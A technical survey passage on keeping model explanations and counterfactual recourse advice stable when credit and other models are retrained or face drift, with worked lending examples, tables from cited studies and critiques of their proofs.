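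Bertsimas, Digalakis and colleagues (2024) give a more extreme example in *Towards Stable Machine Learning Model Retraining via Slowly Varying Sequences*. They generated artificial data with 20 features and trained three models of each type. The first two models used the same ten features but different bootstrap samples (rows drawn at random with replacement). The third used the other ten features. The table shows the squared distance between the models' feature importances, averaged over ten repeats.

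| Model type | New sample, same features | Other features | AUC of the three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.378 | 2.356 | 0.790, 0.795, 0.780 |
| Decision tree | 0.188 | 0.719 | 0.737, 0.755, 0.699 |
| Neural network | 0.062 | 0.300 | 0.860, 0.854, 0.822 |

The first and third logistic regressions share no features, yet their AUCs differ by only 0.01. The first column shows how much feature importances change when only the sample changes. For decision trees, this change is about a quarter of the distance to a model with entirely different inputs.

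### A control for retraining

A lender that compares this year's explanations with last year's needs the same kind of control. It should train several models on fresh samples from a single period and measure how much their explanations differ. The difference between the two years is evidence that the relation between inputs and outcome has changed only if it is larger than the differences among those models.

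The control has to match the real update in the size and overlap of the training sets. Suppose the lender adds new loans to its old ones, and the old loans make up 70% of the new training set. For a weight that behaves like an average, the random difference between the two models is about 42% of what it would be if the training sets were the same sizes but shared no loans. A control with separate samples would overstate the noise and could hide a real change.

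Côté and Côté (2026), in *Quantifying structural stability of transparent models for general insurance pricing*, simulated a model update on three car-insurance datasets. The data had no dates, so they trained the old model on a random 70% of the training data and the new model on all of it. There was no drift, so any change in the model came from the extra data, the new tuning or the training process.

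They studied models that add up a separate curve $f_j$ for each feature, in some cases with further terms for pairs of features. For $n$ cases and a model without such pairs, their measure of change is

$$\text{MSS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_j \left(f_j^{\text{new}}(x_{ij}) - f_j^{\text{old}}(x_{ij})\right)^2$$

If each curve averages zero over the reference sample, its height at an applicant's value is exactly the SHAP value. The measure is then the average squared change in the SHAP values, with no noise from the explainer. When the lender's weights move from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.3, 0.7) and both features have a standard deviation of one, the measure equals 0.18.

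Explainable boosting machines, which build their curves from many small decision trees, changed for two avoidable reasons. Many of the feature pairs that contributed most to the change appeared in only one of the two models. The tuning procedure also chose different settings, in one case raising the maximum number of intervals per feature from 32 to 1,024. Reusing the old settings made the models more stable in most cases and usually increased prediction error by less than 1%. Other differences arose where data were sparse, such as for very old cars, and the natural remedy would be more data.

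### Limits on how far explanations can move

Meyer and colleagues prove a limit on how much an input gradient can change when a developer fine-tunes a neural network, that is, continues training from the old parameters on new data. The first part of the proof limits the change in the parameters, from $\theta_1$ to $\theta_2$:

$$\|\theta_2-\theta_1\| \le \sqrt{\frac{L\,d}{\gamma}} + C$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the old and new datasets, and $L$ is an upper bound on how fast the old model's loss can change as an input moves. Weight decay adds a penalty of $\gamma\|\theta\|^2$ to the loss, which favours small parameters.

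The old parameters' loss on the new data exceeds their loss on the old data by at most $Ld$. Around the new minimum, the penalty makes the loss rise by at least $\gamma$ times the squared distance from that minimum, so the old parameters must lie close to it, or their loss would exceed that first limit. $C$ allows for a difference between the lowest losses on the two datasets.

Quadrupling $\gamma$ halves the first term if everything else stays fixed. For example, with $Ld = 0.01$, raising $\gamma$ from 0.001 to 0.004 lowers the term from 3.2 to 1.6. In practice, changing $\gamma$ also changes $L$, because $L$ depends on the trained model. $C$ also has $\gamma$ in its denominator, so it is not a true constant.

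The proof assumes that the loss is quadratic near the minimum, that the loss on each dataset has a single minimum and that training reaches it. The loss of a neural network usually has many minima. The second step also requires the unpenalised loss to curve upwards at the new minimum, which a minimum of the penalised loss does not guarantee.

A more important restriction is that $d$ depends only on the inputs. Its definition pairs each new case with an old one so that their inputs are as close as possible. If the same applicants returned with all outcomes reversed, $d$ would be zero, although the model would have to change completely. The bound can therefore describe covariate shift but not concept drift.

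The second part of the proof goes from parameters to gradients. For a network with one hidden layer,

$$\text{average change in gradient} \le \bigl(\|\theta\| + \beta\,\phi(\theta)\bigr)\,\|\theta_2-\theta_1\|$$

where $\|\theta\|$ and $\phi(\theta)$ are averages along the straight line from $\theta_1$ to $\theta_2$, and $\beta$ limits the curvature of the activation function. To compute the path norm $\phi(\theta)$, one multiplies the two weights on each route from an input to the output, squares the products, adds them and takes the square root. This part assumes independent, normally distributed inputs and a smooth activation such as softplus, so it does not cover ReLU.

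Together, the two inequalities suggest that strong weight decay and a smooth activation function keep explanations stable. Meyer and colleagues intend the inequalities to guide such choices, not to give numerical estimates. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so explanations can be stable even when the conditions are not met.

### What the experiments found

Meyer and colleagues tested these predictions on networks with five layers, although the theory covers only a single hidden layer. They used three datasets: WHO data on life expectancy by country, applications for home-equity credit (HELOC) and the Adult census data. Only the WHO data had a shift over time, from records before 2012 to the full dataset. For the other two, they added random noise to the training inputs.

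The table gives the WHO results for retraining from scratch. "Shared SHAP features" is the average fraction of leading features that both models had in common, with the same sign. The softplus networks used a weight decay of 0.001.

| Network | Change in gradient | Shared SHAP features | Test accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no weight decay | 0.295 | 0.52 | 93.7% |
| ReLU, weight decay 0.001 | 0.150 | 0.56 | 93.7% |
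| ReLU, weight decay 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.67 | 92.5% |
| Softplus, $\beta = 10$ | 0.102 | 0.61 | 93.2% |
| Softplus, $\beta = 5$ | 0.076 | 0.65 | 92.6% |

Raising weight decay from 0.001 to 0.01 cut the gradient change by 98%, but the share of leading SHAP features in common rose only from 0.56 to 0.67. Much of the drop in gradient change may come from smaller gradients, since weight decay shrinks the weights and, with them, the distance between two gradients. The overlap in leading features does not depend on scale, so its rise is better evidence of a real but modest benefit. Accuracy fell by about one percentage point.

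On HELOC, higher weight decay and lower curvature also made gradients more stable. On Adult, curvature had a weak effect after fine-tuning, and softplus with $\beta = 2$ slightly reduced accuracy after retraining.

The choice of explainer mattered more than either setting. For ReLU networks with a weight decay of 0.001, the next table shows how often the old and new models had the same five leading features with the same signs.

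| Explainer | WHO | HELOC | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 3% | 1% | 38% |
| LIME | 6% | 7% | 84% |
| Kernel SHAP | 5% | 9% | 32% |
| SmoothGrad | 90% | 90% | 94% |

Adult has only six features, which makes agreement easier. SmoothGrad scored high, but it may not have described either model well, because Meyer and colleagues did not measure fidelity. They also did not rerun LIME and SHAP on an unchanged model, so the low scores include an unknown amount of explainer noise. The WHO comparison has no control without drift, so some of the change may come from adding more records.

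In further tests on HELOC, higher learning rates, smaller batches and longer training made gradients less stable. The retrained model was most similar to the base model after about 20 epochs (passes through the data) and then became less similar, whether the base model had trained for 20 or 60 epochs. Stopping early or lowering the learning rate can therefore make gradients more stable, as long as the model has learned enough to predict well.

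Fine-tuning changed the parameters less than retraining did. For the WHO network with ReLU and a weight decay of 0.001, the parameters changed by 1.53 with fine-tuning and 3.50 with retraining, and the gradient changed by 0.122 and 0.150. This comparison is rough because the fine-tuning experiment also trained the original model for far longer. In the retraining experiments, both models started from the same random parameters, so a lender that draws new starting parameters at each update should expect less stability.

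Among tree-based models, random forests gave more stable explanations than single trees. Stronger regularisation of XGBoost made SHAP explanations more stable but had no consistent effect on LIME explanations.

### Choosing models that vary slowly

A developer can also train many good models and choose one that resembles its predecessor. Bertsimas and colleagues do this for a whole sequence of periods:

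1. For each period, train a set of candidate models on all data up to that point.
2. Discard every candidate whose loss is more than a tolerance $\alpha$ above that of the best one. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the loss may be at most 1% higher.
3. From each period's remaining candidates, choose one so that the total distance between consecutive models is as small as possible.

The distance can be based on coefficients, tree structure or feature importances. Step 3 is a shortest-path problem. With 25 candidates in each of ten periods, there are about 95 trillion sequences, but the algorithm needs only the 5,625 distances between candidates in consecutive periods.

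Suppose last year's best model has weights of (0.5, 0.1) on salary and pay, and this year's best has (0.1, 0.5). If a model with weights (0.3, 0.3) is within the tolerance in both years, the method chooses it both times and the explanations stay the same. *Stable Update of Regression Trees* (2024) instead measures and limits the change in predictions. Limiting that change would not reliably prevent the weights from swapping, because the two best models give nearly the same prediction for anyone whose salary and pay are about equal.

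Bertsimas and colleagues compared their method with choosing the most accurate candidate model at each retraining. They used three datasets: hospital records, for predicting death or hospice care; school photographs from 1930 to 2013; and news headlines from 2012 to 2018. The averages below cover four types of model on all three datasets. A negative loss means the slowly varying models were more accurate.

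| Tolerance | Average reduction in change | Average accuracy lost | Reduction, hospital neural network | Accuracy lost, hospital neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 22% | 0.4% | 34% | 1.4% |
| 0.02 | 27% | 0.2% | 49% | −4.5% |
| 0.05 | 30% | 0.6% | 74% | −0.4% |
| 0.1 | 31% | 1.9% | 84% | 15.0% |

The paper's headline result, a 30% gain in stability for a 2% loss of predictive power, matches the last row. The neural network for the hospital data accounts for most of that loss, and without it the average is 0.7%. This network lost 15% at a tolerance of 10%, although the paper states that the loss on new data was always smaller than the tolerance. A tolerance of 0.05 gave almost the same average stability with a third of the loss in predictive power.

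These figures compare neighbouring models within one sequence, but the developer recomputes the sequence at each update and deploys only its last model. Users therefore experience the change between the last models of successive sequences. For XGBoost, this change was on average 12% smaller over ten updates than with the most accurate candidates, though it was larger at the first update. The paper also proves a limit on this change, but the proof requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, which the paper's squared distances for coefficients and importances do not.

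Making one importance measure more stable also stabilizes others only slightly. When Bertsimas and colleagues chose XGBoost models for stability in the algorithm's built-in importance measure, the average change in SHAP values fell only from 0.086 to 0.081. A lender that sends SHAP explanations to applicants should therefore use SHAP values to measure the distance between models, with the same reference sample for all candidates.

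Côté and Côté tested a simpler method, in which the new model starts from the old model's predictions and learns only a correction. This anchoring reduced the structural change in explainable boosting machines by roughly half or more in eight of nine combinations of dataset and outcome. It reduced changes in predictions by 30 to 88%, usually while increasing error by less than 1%. Because the updates contained no drift, the experiment measured how well anchoring suppresses noise, but not how much it delays a necessary change.

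### Averaging explanations over several models

Another way to avoid depending on one arbitrary model is to average the explanations of several models. Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond single-model XAI*, combined a neural network, a random forest and a k-nearest-neighbours classifier, which predicts the most common class among similar training cases. They computed each model's attributions with a different method, scaled each attribution vector to unit length and averaged the vectors.

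They measured robustness by the rank correlation between the explanations of similar inputs. On the Adult dataset, the average scored 75%, compared with 61% for nearest neighbours, 85% for the neural network and 89% for the random forest. It scored below the best single model on all five datasets. They did not retrain the models over time, so the study does not show whether averaging reduces changes in explanations between updates.

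The statistical benefit of averaging depends on what varies between the models. In the example with 1,000 loans, averaging 25 models trained on separate samples would cut the chance of ranking pay above salary from 31% to 0.6%. But a lender with 25,000 loans could get much the same result by training one model on all of them. Averaging models with different random seeds removes the effect of the seed but not the effect of a limited sample.

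The main drawback of averaging explanations across models is that the result can be unfaithful to the deployed model. Suppose three equally accurate models have weights for salary and pay of (0.6, 0), (0, 0.6) and (0.3, 0.3). If the lender uses the first model, the average of (0.3, 0.3) gives weight to pay even though that model ignores it. Opposing attributions can also cancel. Vascotto and colleagues point out that values of 1, 1 and −2 average to zero, so a feature that strongly affects all three models would appear irrelevant.

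The lender can solve the first problem by also deploying the average of the models. If all the models' SHAP values are computed with the same reference sample, their average is exactly the SHAP explanation of the averaged model. This equality does not hold for the combination that Vascotto and colleagues tested, because they used different explainers and rescaled the results. Deploying the average requires the lender to run every model for each decision.

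A more cautious option is a consensus partial order, which *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* attributes to work from 2023. It ranks one feature above another only if all the good models agree. If they all put debt above missed payments but disagree about salary and pay, the explanation reports the first ranking and leaves the other two unranked. The applicant gets less information, but all of it is true of the deployed model, provided that model was among the good models.

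### Explanations in continual learning

Some systems learn from each new batch without retraining on all earlier data. Neural networks trained this way tend to forget what they learned before. A common remedy is replay, which stores some old examples and mixes them with the new ones.

*Drifting explanations in continual learning* (Cossu, Spinnato and colleagues, 2024) studies networks that learn new classes in stages, for example the digits 0 and 1, then 2 and 3. It compares their final explanations with those of a model that learned from all the data at once. The first metric adds up the positive attributions in each explanation and squares the difference between the two sums. It cannot detect a change from (1.2, 0.4) to (0.4, 1.2), because the sum stays the same. A second metric therefore compares small neighbourhoods of pixels or time steps. The table gives the second metric's values for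 SHAP explanations of the first class, where lower is better.

| Data and network | Accuracy without replay | Accuracy with replay | Drift without replay | Drift with replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, feedforward | 20% | 85% | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Small colour images, convolutional | 19% | 51% | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Speech, convolutional | 18% | 92% | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| Speech, fully trained recurrent | 18% | 90% | 0.52 | 0.52 |
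| Speech, partly random recurrent | 18% | 94% | 0.10 | 0.08 |

Replay usually brought explanations closer to those of the jointly trained model, but far less reliably than it restored accuracy. For the fully trained recurrent network, replay raised accuracy from 18% to 90% but left the SHAP drift for this class unchanged. The drift measured with DeepLIFT, a different explainer, fell from 0.85 to 0.42. A second replay method, which selects stored examples by their gradients, increased the SHAP drift on the colour images from 0.28 to 0.36.

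Cossu and colleagues conclude that accuracy is a poor guide to whether explanations have drifted. Their comparison between types of network is less convincing. The partly random network had a drift of only 0.10 even when it had forgotten almost everything, so drift values may not be comparable between networks. The researchers also did not compare two jointly trained models with different random seeds, so the drift of 0.52 could be ordinary disagreement between equally good models and have little to do with continual learning.

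Replay works well in these tests because old examples remain correct. A picture of a zero still shows a zero after the network has learned other digits. But a lender's old loans can become misleading when interest rates change, and replaying them then teaches the model a relation that no longer holds.

### When stability delays a necessary change

All of these methods discourage change, whether it comes from noise or from the world. The cost is easy to calculate for a single weight in a linear model. Suppose the lender retrains every quarter on new loans only, and these loans alone would give an estimate $\hat w$. To keep the model stable, the lender minimises $(w-\hat w)^2 + k(w-w_{\text{old}})^2$, where $k$ is the strength of the anchor. The result is a running average like the one in iPFI, with $\alpha = 1/(1+k)$:

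$$w = \frac{\hat w + k\,w_{\text{old}}}{1+k}$$

The second column below shows the typical change between updates when only the sample varies, as a share of the change without an anchor. The other columns show how much of a sudden real change is still missing from the model.

| Strength $k$ | Needless change | Missing after one quarter | Missing after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
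| 1 | 41% | 50% | 6% |
| 3 | 19% | 75% | 32% |
| 9 | 7% | 90% | 66% |

If higher interest rates raise the correct weight for debt from 0.6 to 0.9, a model with $k = 3$ has reached only about 0.81 after a year. Its explanations remain faithful because they report the weight the lender's decisions actually give to debt, but those decisions understate the risk of debt. Anchoring therefore makes the model less accurate and slower to adapt, while averaging explanations without changing the model makes the explanations less faithful.

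Training on all past data has a similar effect even without an anchor. If the lender has 24 months of loans from before the change and six from after it, a linear model that weights all the loans equally gives debt a weight of 0.66. In the experiments by Bertsimas and colleagues, the slowly varying models and the most accurate candidates both learned from all earlier periods. Both therefore have this delay, so comparing them cannot reveal it. The hospital data also had no obvious shifts.

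The accuracy tolerance offers some protection because a badly outdated model will exceed it, but it applies only to the average over all cases. Suppose the best model has a loss of 0.200, and an older one is just as good except for 5% of applicants, for whom its loss is 0.400. The older model's average loss is 0.210, so it passes at a tolerance of 0.05. The method could keep the older model for stability even though that model's decisions for this group had become much worse.

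The cost of delaying retraining also depends on how many decisions the model makes. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) adds up the costs of prediction errors in each period and of every retraining. If an outdated model costs a lender an extra $5,000 a month and retraining costs $20,000, a delay of more than four months costs more than the update. The lender could also count the cost of explaining changed reasons to applicants, but this cost should not be so large that it prevents necessary updates.

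At each update, the lender can check whether an anchor is keeping the model from learning a real change by training a second model on recent loans without the anchor. It then compares the two on the newest outcomes, overall and for each large group of applicants. If the model without the anchor is better by more than the control models differ among themselves, the lender should deploy it and let the explanations change. When SGShift has identified debt as the feature behind the loss in performance, the lender can instead release only the weight for debt and keep the others anchored. Because SGShift can miss features that have changed, this partly anchored model must pass the same comparison before the lender deploys it.

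## Giving advice that survives a model update

A refused applicant often cares more about what to change than about which features counted. A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the case that would have altered the decision, for example "with $10,000 more income, you would have got the loan". Recourse is advice built on such an explanation. The applicant makes the change, applies again and expects approval. If the lender updates its model in the meantime, the applicant may follow the advice fully and still be refused. *A Series of Unfortunate Counterfactual Events* (Ferrario and Loi, 2020) is named after this outcome.

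Advice is valid if the model approves the changed case. The lender can check this for the current model with a single prediction, but the applicant needs advice that is also valid for a future model.

### Why the cheapest advice fails first

Most methods look for the approved case that takes the applicant the least effort to reach. That case lies on the decision boundary, because an applicant who goes past the boundary could do slightly less and still be approved.

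Suppose a lender approves applicants when $x_1 + x_2 - 3 \ge 0$, where the features are income and savings in suitable units. An applicant at (1, 1) has a score of −1. The nearest approved point is (1.5, 1.5), which is 0.71 away and has a score of exactly zero. If an update changes the weights by $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$, the new score at that point is $1.5\,(\delta_1 + \delta_2)$. This is negative for half of all directions of change, so even a tiny update can invalidate the advice to aim for that point.

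Advice based on a neural network can stop working when the network is retrained. In *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks With Probabilistic Guarantees*, Hamman, Noorani and colleagues (2023) retrained a network on the HELOC credit data 50 times with different random starting parameters. Only 13.5% of the advice that asked for the smallest change, measured by Euclidean distance, stayed valid. One likely reason is that the search finds small regions of inputs that one particular network happens to classify favorably, and these regions disappear when the network is retrained.

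To protect the applicant, the lender can require approval under every change in the weights with a Euclidean norm of up to $\epsilon$. The worst such change lowers the score at $x'$ by $\epsilon\,\|x'\|$, so the advice must satisfy

$$x'_1 + x'_2 - 3 \ge \epsilon\,\|x'\|$$

The cheapest solution has two equal coordinates, $3/(2-\sqrt{2}\,\epsilon)$.

| Largest weight change $\epsilon$ | Advice | Distance | Extra cost |
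|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1.50, 1.50) | 0.71 | – |
| 0.1 | (1.61, 1.61) | 0.87 | 23% |
| 0.2 | (1.75, 1.75) | 1.06 | 49% |
| 0.5 | (2.32, 2.32) | 1.87 | 164% |
| 1.0 | (5.12, 5.12) | 5.83 | 724% |

At $\epsilon = 1.41$, no advice is guaranteed to survive, because the update could set both weights to zero. Advice is also less reliable if the lender underestimates the size of the update. If the weights change by a norm of 0.4 in a random direction, the advice for $\epsilon = 0.2$ fails one time in three.

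The robust point is safer advice but a less accurate explanation. The current model approves an applicant at (1.75, 1.75), but "you needed 1.75" is false, since 1.5 was enough. A lender can avoid this conflict by giving the boundary as the reason for the refusal and the robust point as the target.

### Optimising against the worst model

Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, introduced ROAR (RObust Algorithmic Recourse), which applies this idea to trained models. It looks for the advice $x''$ that solves

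$$\min_{x''}\;\max_{\delta \in \Delta}\;\ell\bigl(f_{w+\delta}(x''),\,1\bigr) + \lambda\,c(x, x'')$$

Here $\Delta$ is the set of weight changes the advice should survive, $\ell$ is a penalty for falling short of approval, $c$ is the applicant's effort, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between penalty and effort. ROAR alternates between finding the weight change that does the most damage to the current advice and adjusting the advice a little to reduce that damage. For a neural network, ROAR works on LIME's linear approximation.

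Upadhyay and colleagues tested ROAR on three real changes in data: a correction to the German Credit data, a change of years in a set of Californian small-business loans, and a change of school in a set of student records from two Portuguese schools. The table compares ROAR with a standard method that searches for nearby advice by following the model's gradient. Cost is the sum of the absolute changes in the features.

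| Data and model | Standard: cost | Standard: valid after update | ROAR: cost | ROAR: valid before update | ROAR: valid after update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit, logistic regression | 1.02 | 54% | 3.13 | 100% | 94% |
| Business loans, logistic regression | 3.57 | 31% | 3.14 | 99% | 98% |
| Students, logistic regression | 8.37 | 29% | 10.88 | 100% | 67% |
| German Credit, neural network | 0.55 | 47% | 1.83 | 78% | 72% |
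| Business loans, neural network | 3.78 | 52% | 4.90 | 98% | 97% |
| Students, neural network | 10.09 | 48% | 21.05 | 100% | 97% |

ROAR's advice survived more often in every row, but on German Credit its cost was about three times as high. For the neural network on those data, 22% of the advice did not work even on the original model, probably because the linear approximation was poor. On the business loans, ROAR's advice for logistic regression had a lower cost than the standard method's, so the standard search had not found the lowest-cost option. Another method found valid advice at a cost of 1.50, less than half of ROAR's, but only 16% survived the update.

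ROAR also doesn't always find the best robust advice. In *Optimal Robust Recourse with $L^p$-Bounded Model Change*, Kyaw, Kayastha and Jabbari (2025) compared it with an exact algorithm for linear models, using the same limit on the sum of absolute weight changes. They scored the advice by combining the penalty under the worst model with the weighted effort, so lower scores are better. ROAR's score was 21 to 100% above the optimum on German Credit and 63 to 2,500% above it on the business loans, though the largest percentages occurred where the optimum was only 0.03 or 0.04. ROAR also tended to change many more features, and sometimes all of them, which makes the advice harder to follow.

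The way a lender limits the weight changes also affects how much an applicant has to change. In the example with income and savings, if the absolute weight changes can sum to at most 0.2, following robust advice takes a 33% larger change than reaching the nearest approved point. If each weight can change by up to 0.2 at the same time, this rises to 75%.

Kyaw and colleagues state their optimality theorem for all $L^p$ norms with finite $p$, but the proof assumes that the worst update changes only one weight. That assumption holds for the sum of absolute changes, which they used in the experiments, but not for the Euclidean norm. For example, the point (1.67, 1.67) survives a cut of 0.2 in either weight but not a cut of 0.14 in both, which has about the same Euclidean norm.

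### Probabilistic guarantees

Protection against the worst case can be expensive, so other methods aim for advice that will probably survive. Hamman and colleagues draw $k$ random points $x_i$ around the advice $x$ and compute its stability:

$$R = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\bigl(m(x_i) - \gamma\,\|x - x_i\|\bigr)$$

where $m$ is the model's approval probability and $\gamma$ limits how steeply the old or new model can change. They prove that the new model's approval probability at $x$ is very likely to be at least $R - \epsilon$ when $k$ is large.

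However, the proof assumes that the outputs of the possible new models average to the old model's output at every point. Concept drift breaks this assumption. After a rise in interest rates, for example, nearly every retrained model will be stricter than the old one. The proof also assumes that the new model's average output around the advice differs from the old model's by less than half of $\epsilon$, so drawing more points does not protect against a larger change. $\gamma$ is usually unknown, and the version that Hamman and colleagues tested replaces the term containing it with an estimate that the theorem does not cover.

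That version still worked well after retraining on nearly the same data. On HELOC, it raised validity under new starting parameters from 39% to 98%, while the sum of absolute changes required rose from 0.40 to 1.02. ROAR reached 93% with a sum of 1.69. Across three datasets, the new method's advice required 2.5 to 5.3 times as much change as the advice requiring the least.

*Counterfactual Explanations with Probabilistic Guarantees on their Robustness to Model Change* (Stępka, Stefanowski and Lango, 2024) presents BetaRCE, a method that works with any type of model. The lender specifies the updates it expects, such as new random seeds or resampled training data, and trains a set of models with those changes. BetaRCE then adjusts the advice until enough of these models would approve an applicant who followed it. If the lender trains 32 models and wants 95% confidence that the advice has at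 least a 90% chance of surviving an update, all 32 must approve.

On HELOC with resampled training data, 88% of this advice survived, slightly below the promised 90%. Stępka and colleagues attribute the gap to the confidence level. But if 32 out of 32 approvals were a fair test, their formula would give an expected survival rate of about 98%. BetaRCE tries many candidate points on the same 32 models, so it probably selects some that suit those models by chance. A lender could detect this by checking the final advice on a second set of models not used in the search.

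### The newest comparison

Published results for the same method can differ widely. When models were retrained on HELOC with new seeds, ROAR's advice survived in 93% of cases in Hamman and colleagues' experiment but in only 59% in Stępka and colleagues' experiment. Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, therefore tested six robust methods on the same neural networks and the same updates. For each of four datasets, they trained five networks and made 200 changed versions of each network, covering eight kinds of change.

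In the table, "works" is the share of all requests that led to advice valid both before the update and, on average, after it. Distance is the average change per feature, relative to the feature's typical spread.

| Method | HELOC: works | HELOC: distance | Breast cancer: works | Breast cancer: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 52% | 0.44 | 68% | 1.16 |
| ROAR | 86% | 0.48 | 95% | 1.23 |
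| APΔS | 94% | 0.36 | 53% | 0.69 |
| BetaRCE | 98% | 0.92 | 97% | 1.86 |
| RNCE | 99% | 0.95 | 99% | 1.57 |
| RobX, balanced | 100% | 0.96 | 100% | 1.92 |
| RobX, strict | 100% | 1.37 | 100% | 2.62 |

RobX moves the advice towards a training case around which the model gives consistently favourable outputs. It was the most reliable method on all four datasets, but its advice required large changes. The strict setting made these changes much larger, with almost no further benefit.

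APΔS and RNCE come with guarantees for small changes in a network's weights. Such changes altered only 0.95% of predictions in the comparison, while retraining on resampled data altered 4.9%. On the breast-cancer data, 94% of APΔS's advice survived small weight changes, but only 11% survived retraining from new starting parameters. RNCE's advice usually survived retraining too, although its guarantee does not cover retraining. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) criticises methods with formal guarantees for defining model change this narrowly and for working mainly with neural networks.

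APΔS did much better on HELOC, possibly because it protected against larger weight changes there. Kostrzewa and Zięba set the limit on these changes using a short run of further training. HELOC provided more new cases for this run, and its limit was about six times as large as the one for breast cancer. A lender that sets this limit from small updates may therefore underestimate how much full retraining will change the model.

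None of the eight kinds of change was covariate shift or concept drift. The added data came from the same population, and the changed outcomes were random errors. The near-perfect results for RobX therefore apply to routine retraining and may not hold after a change in the economy.

### When time itself invalidates the advice

Advice can also fail when the lender keeps the same model. Suppose the applicant at (1, 1) follows the robust advice to raise both features by 0.75, but rising living costs reduce both by 0.3 in the meantime. The applicant ends up at (1.45, 1.45), with a total of 2.9, and is refused again.

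In *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*, De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024) prove that for any fixed safety margin, there is a trend that eventually makes it insufficient. Their method, T-SAR, forecasts the applicant's likely features when the advice takes effect and optimises the advice against the worst of the sampled forecasts. They tested it on three datasets with added artificial trends, and trained the forecasts on data up to step 50. The table shows the share of valid advice. For the methods without a forecast, it gives the best of six results at each step, which favours those methods.

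| Data | Step 60: best without forecast | Step 60: T-SAR | Step 100: best without forecast | Step 100: T-SAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 97% | 95% | 97% | 96% |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 94% | 100% | 87% | 78% |
| Loan | 65% | 89% | 39% | 72% |

Forecasting helped greatly on the loan data, but the standard deviation across ten runs was 41 percentage points at step 100, so T-SAR must have done badly in some of them. On COMPAS, T-SAR fell behind because the forecast underestimated the trend. De Toni and colleagues could not test the method on real repeat applications because banks rarely publish such records.

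Advice can itself cause the model change that invalidates it. If many applicants close unused credit cards because the lender recommended it, their scores may improve without any change in their risk of default. A model retrained on their loans would give unused cards less weight, and later applicants who followed the same advice could be rejected. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) calls advice performatively valid if it still works under the best model for the population after people have acted on it.

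### Should the lender keep its word?

A lender could promise to honour its original advice instead of asking applicants to do more. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) reports that the legal scholar Sandra Wachter and colleagues proposed that the law should treat a counterfactual explanation as a promise. An applicant who made the recommended changes would get the loan, even if the model had since changed. Wachter and colleagues suggested a contract that would hold for a specified period.

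The policies distribute the costs differently. The efforts in the table come from the example with income and savings.

| Policy | Cost to the applicant | Cost to the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest advice, no promise | Effort of 0.71 and the risk of a second refusal | Loss of trust |
| Robust advice, no promise | Effort of 1.06, and a smaller risk of refusal | Fewer applicants may manage the change |
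| Cheapest advice with a promise | Effort of 0.71, but possibly a loan they cannot repay | Losses on loans that the new model would refuse |

Robust advice requires 0.35 more effort than the easiest advice from every applicant, including those for whom the easiest advice would still have worked after the update. If robust advice always succeeds, it takes less effort per approval whenever fewer than 67% of the easiest recommendations survive the update. This comparison treats a failed attempt as worthless, although an applicant who narrowly misses the new boundary may need only a little more effort and time.

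The cost of a promise depends on why the model changed. If retraining moved the boundary only by chance, the new model's refusal is hardly better justified than the old model's approval, so honouring the advice should cost the lender little on average. If the risk of default has risen, the lender will lose money on many of these loans, and borrowers who default will suffer as well. Ferrario and Loi argue that a lender that kept every promise in a severe downturn could collapse. They also point out that the lender could pass the cost to other borrowers by raising interest rates on safer loans.

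Ferrario and Loi suggest adding past advice to the training data as approved cases, so that the retrained model learns to approve people who followed it. But these cases are hypothetical applicants with no repayment record. If repayment has become less likely, their labels will make the model underestimate the risk. An explicit exception for people who followed the advice would let the lender honour it without distorting decisions about everyone else.

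The other proposal is a conditional promise. The lender could set an expiry date and name the circumstances that would cancel the promise, such as a specified fall in a public economic index. It could also say how often it expects to honour its advice, for example 90% of the time in normal conditions and 70% in a downturn. Such figures are useful to applicants only if an independent auditor can check them and the lender cannot choose afterwards which applicants' advice to honour.

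For routine retraining, a promise with an expiry date puts the risk on the lender. The lender decides when to update the model and can estimate the cost by testing old advice on retrained models. The promise should state target values, such as income and savings of 1.5 each on the day of the new application, because a promise based on an increase of 0.5 would leave it unclear who bears the loss if living costs rise.

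## Explaining language models as texts and weights change

The texts given to a language model drift as people write about new topics and give old words new meanings, and the model's weights change when developers fine-tune it. Either change can make an explanation outdated, whether it scores the words of a text or describes the model's internal activity.

### Word attributions on later texts

*On the Impact of Temporal Concept Drift on Model Explanations* (Zhao, Chrysostomou and colleagues, 2022) was an early test of attributions over time. The study fine-tuned BERT, a language model from 2018, separately on six datasets: one of news topics, two of fact-checked claims and three of customer reviews. Each classifier had one test set from the same period as its training data and two from later periods. For Yelp reviews, the training data ended in 2018 and the last test set began in 2021.

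Eight attribution methods scored the words of each text. Zhao and colleagues measured fidelity with comprehensiveness and sufficiency tests, scaled by how far the predicted probability falls without any text. Suppose a classifier gives its prediction a probability of 0.9 with the full text and 0.3 with no text. If the probability is 0.5 without the highest-scoring words, comprehensiveness is 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. If it is 0.8 with only those words, sufficiency is 0.5/0.6, or 0.83. The researchers then divided each score by the score for randomly chosen words, so a result below 1 is worse than choosing words at random.

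They expected fidelity to fall along with accuracy on later texts, but it rose for some methods and fell for others, with no consistent link to accuracy. Scaled attention, which multiplies the weights that BERT gives to words by their gradients, was the most faithful method in most tests. On Yelp, it scored at least 2.16 times as high as random words in every period. LIME and GradientSHAP (a gradient-based approximation of SHAP) did not beat random words, and DeepLIFT generally did not either.

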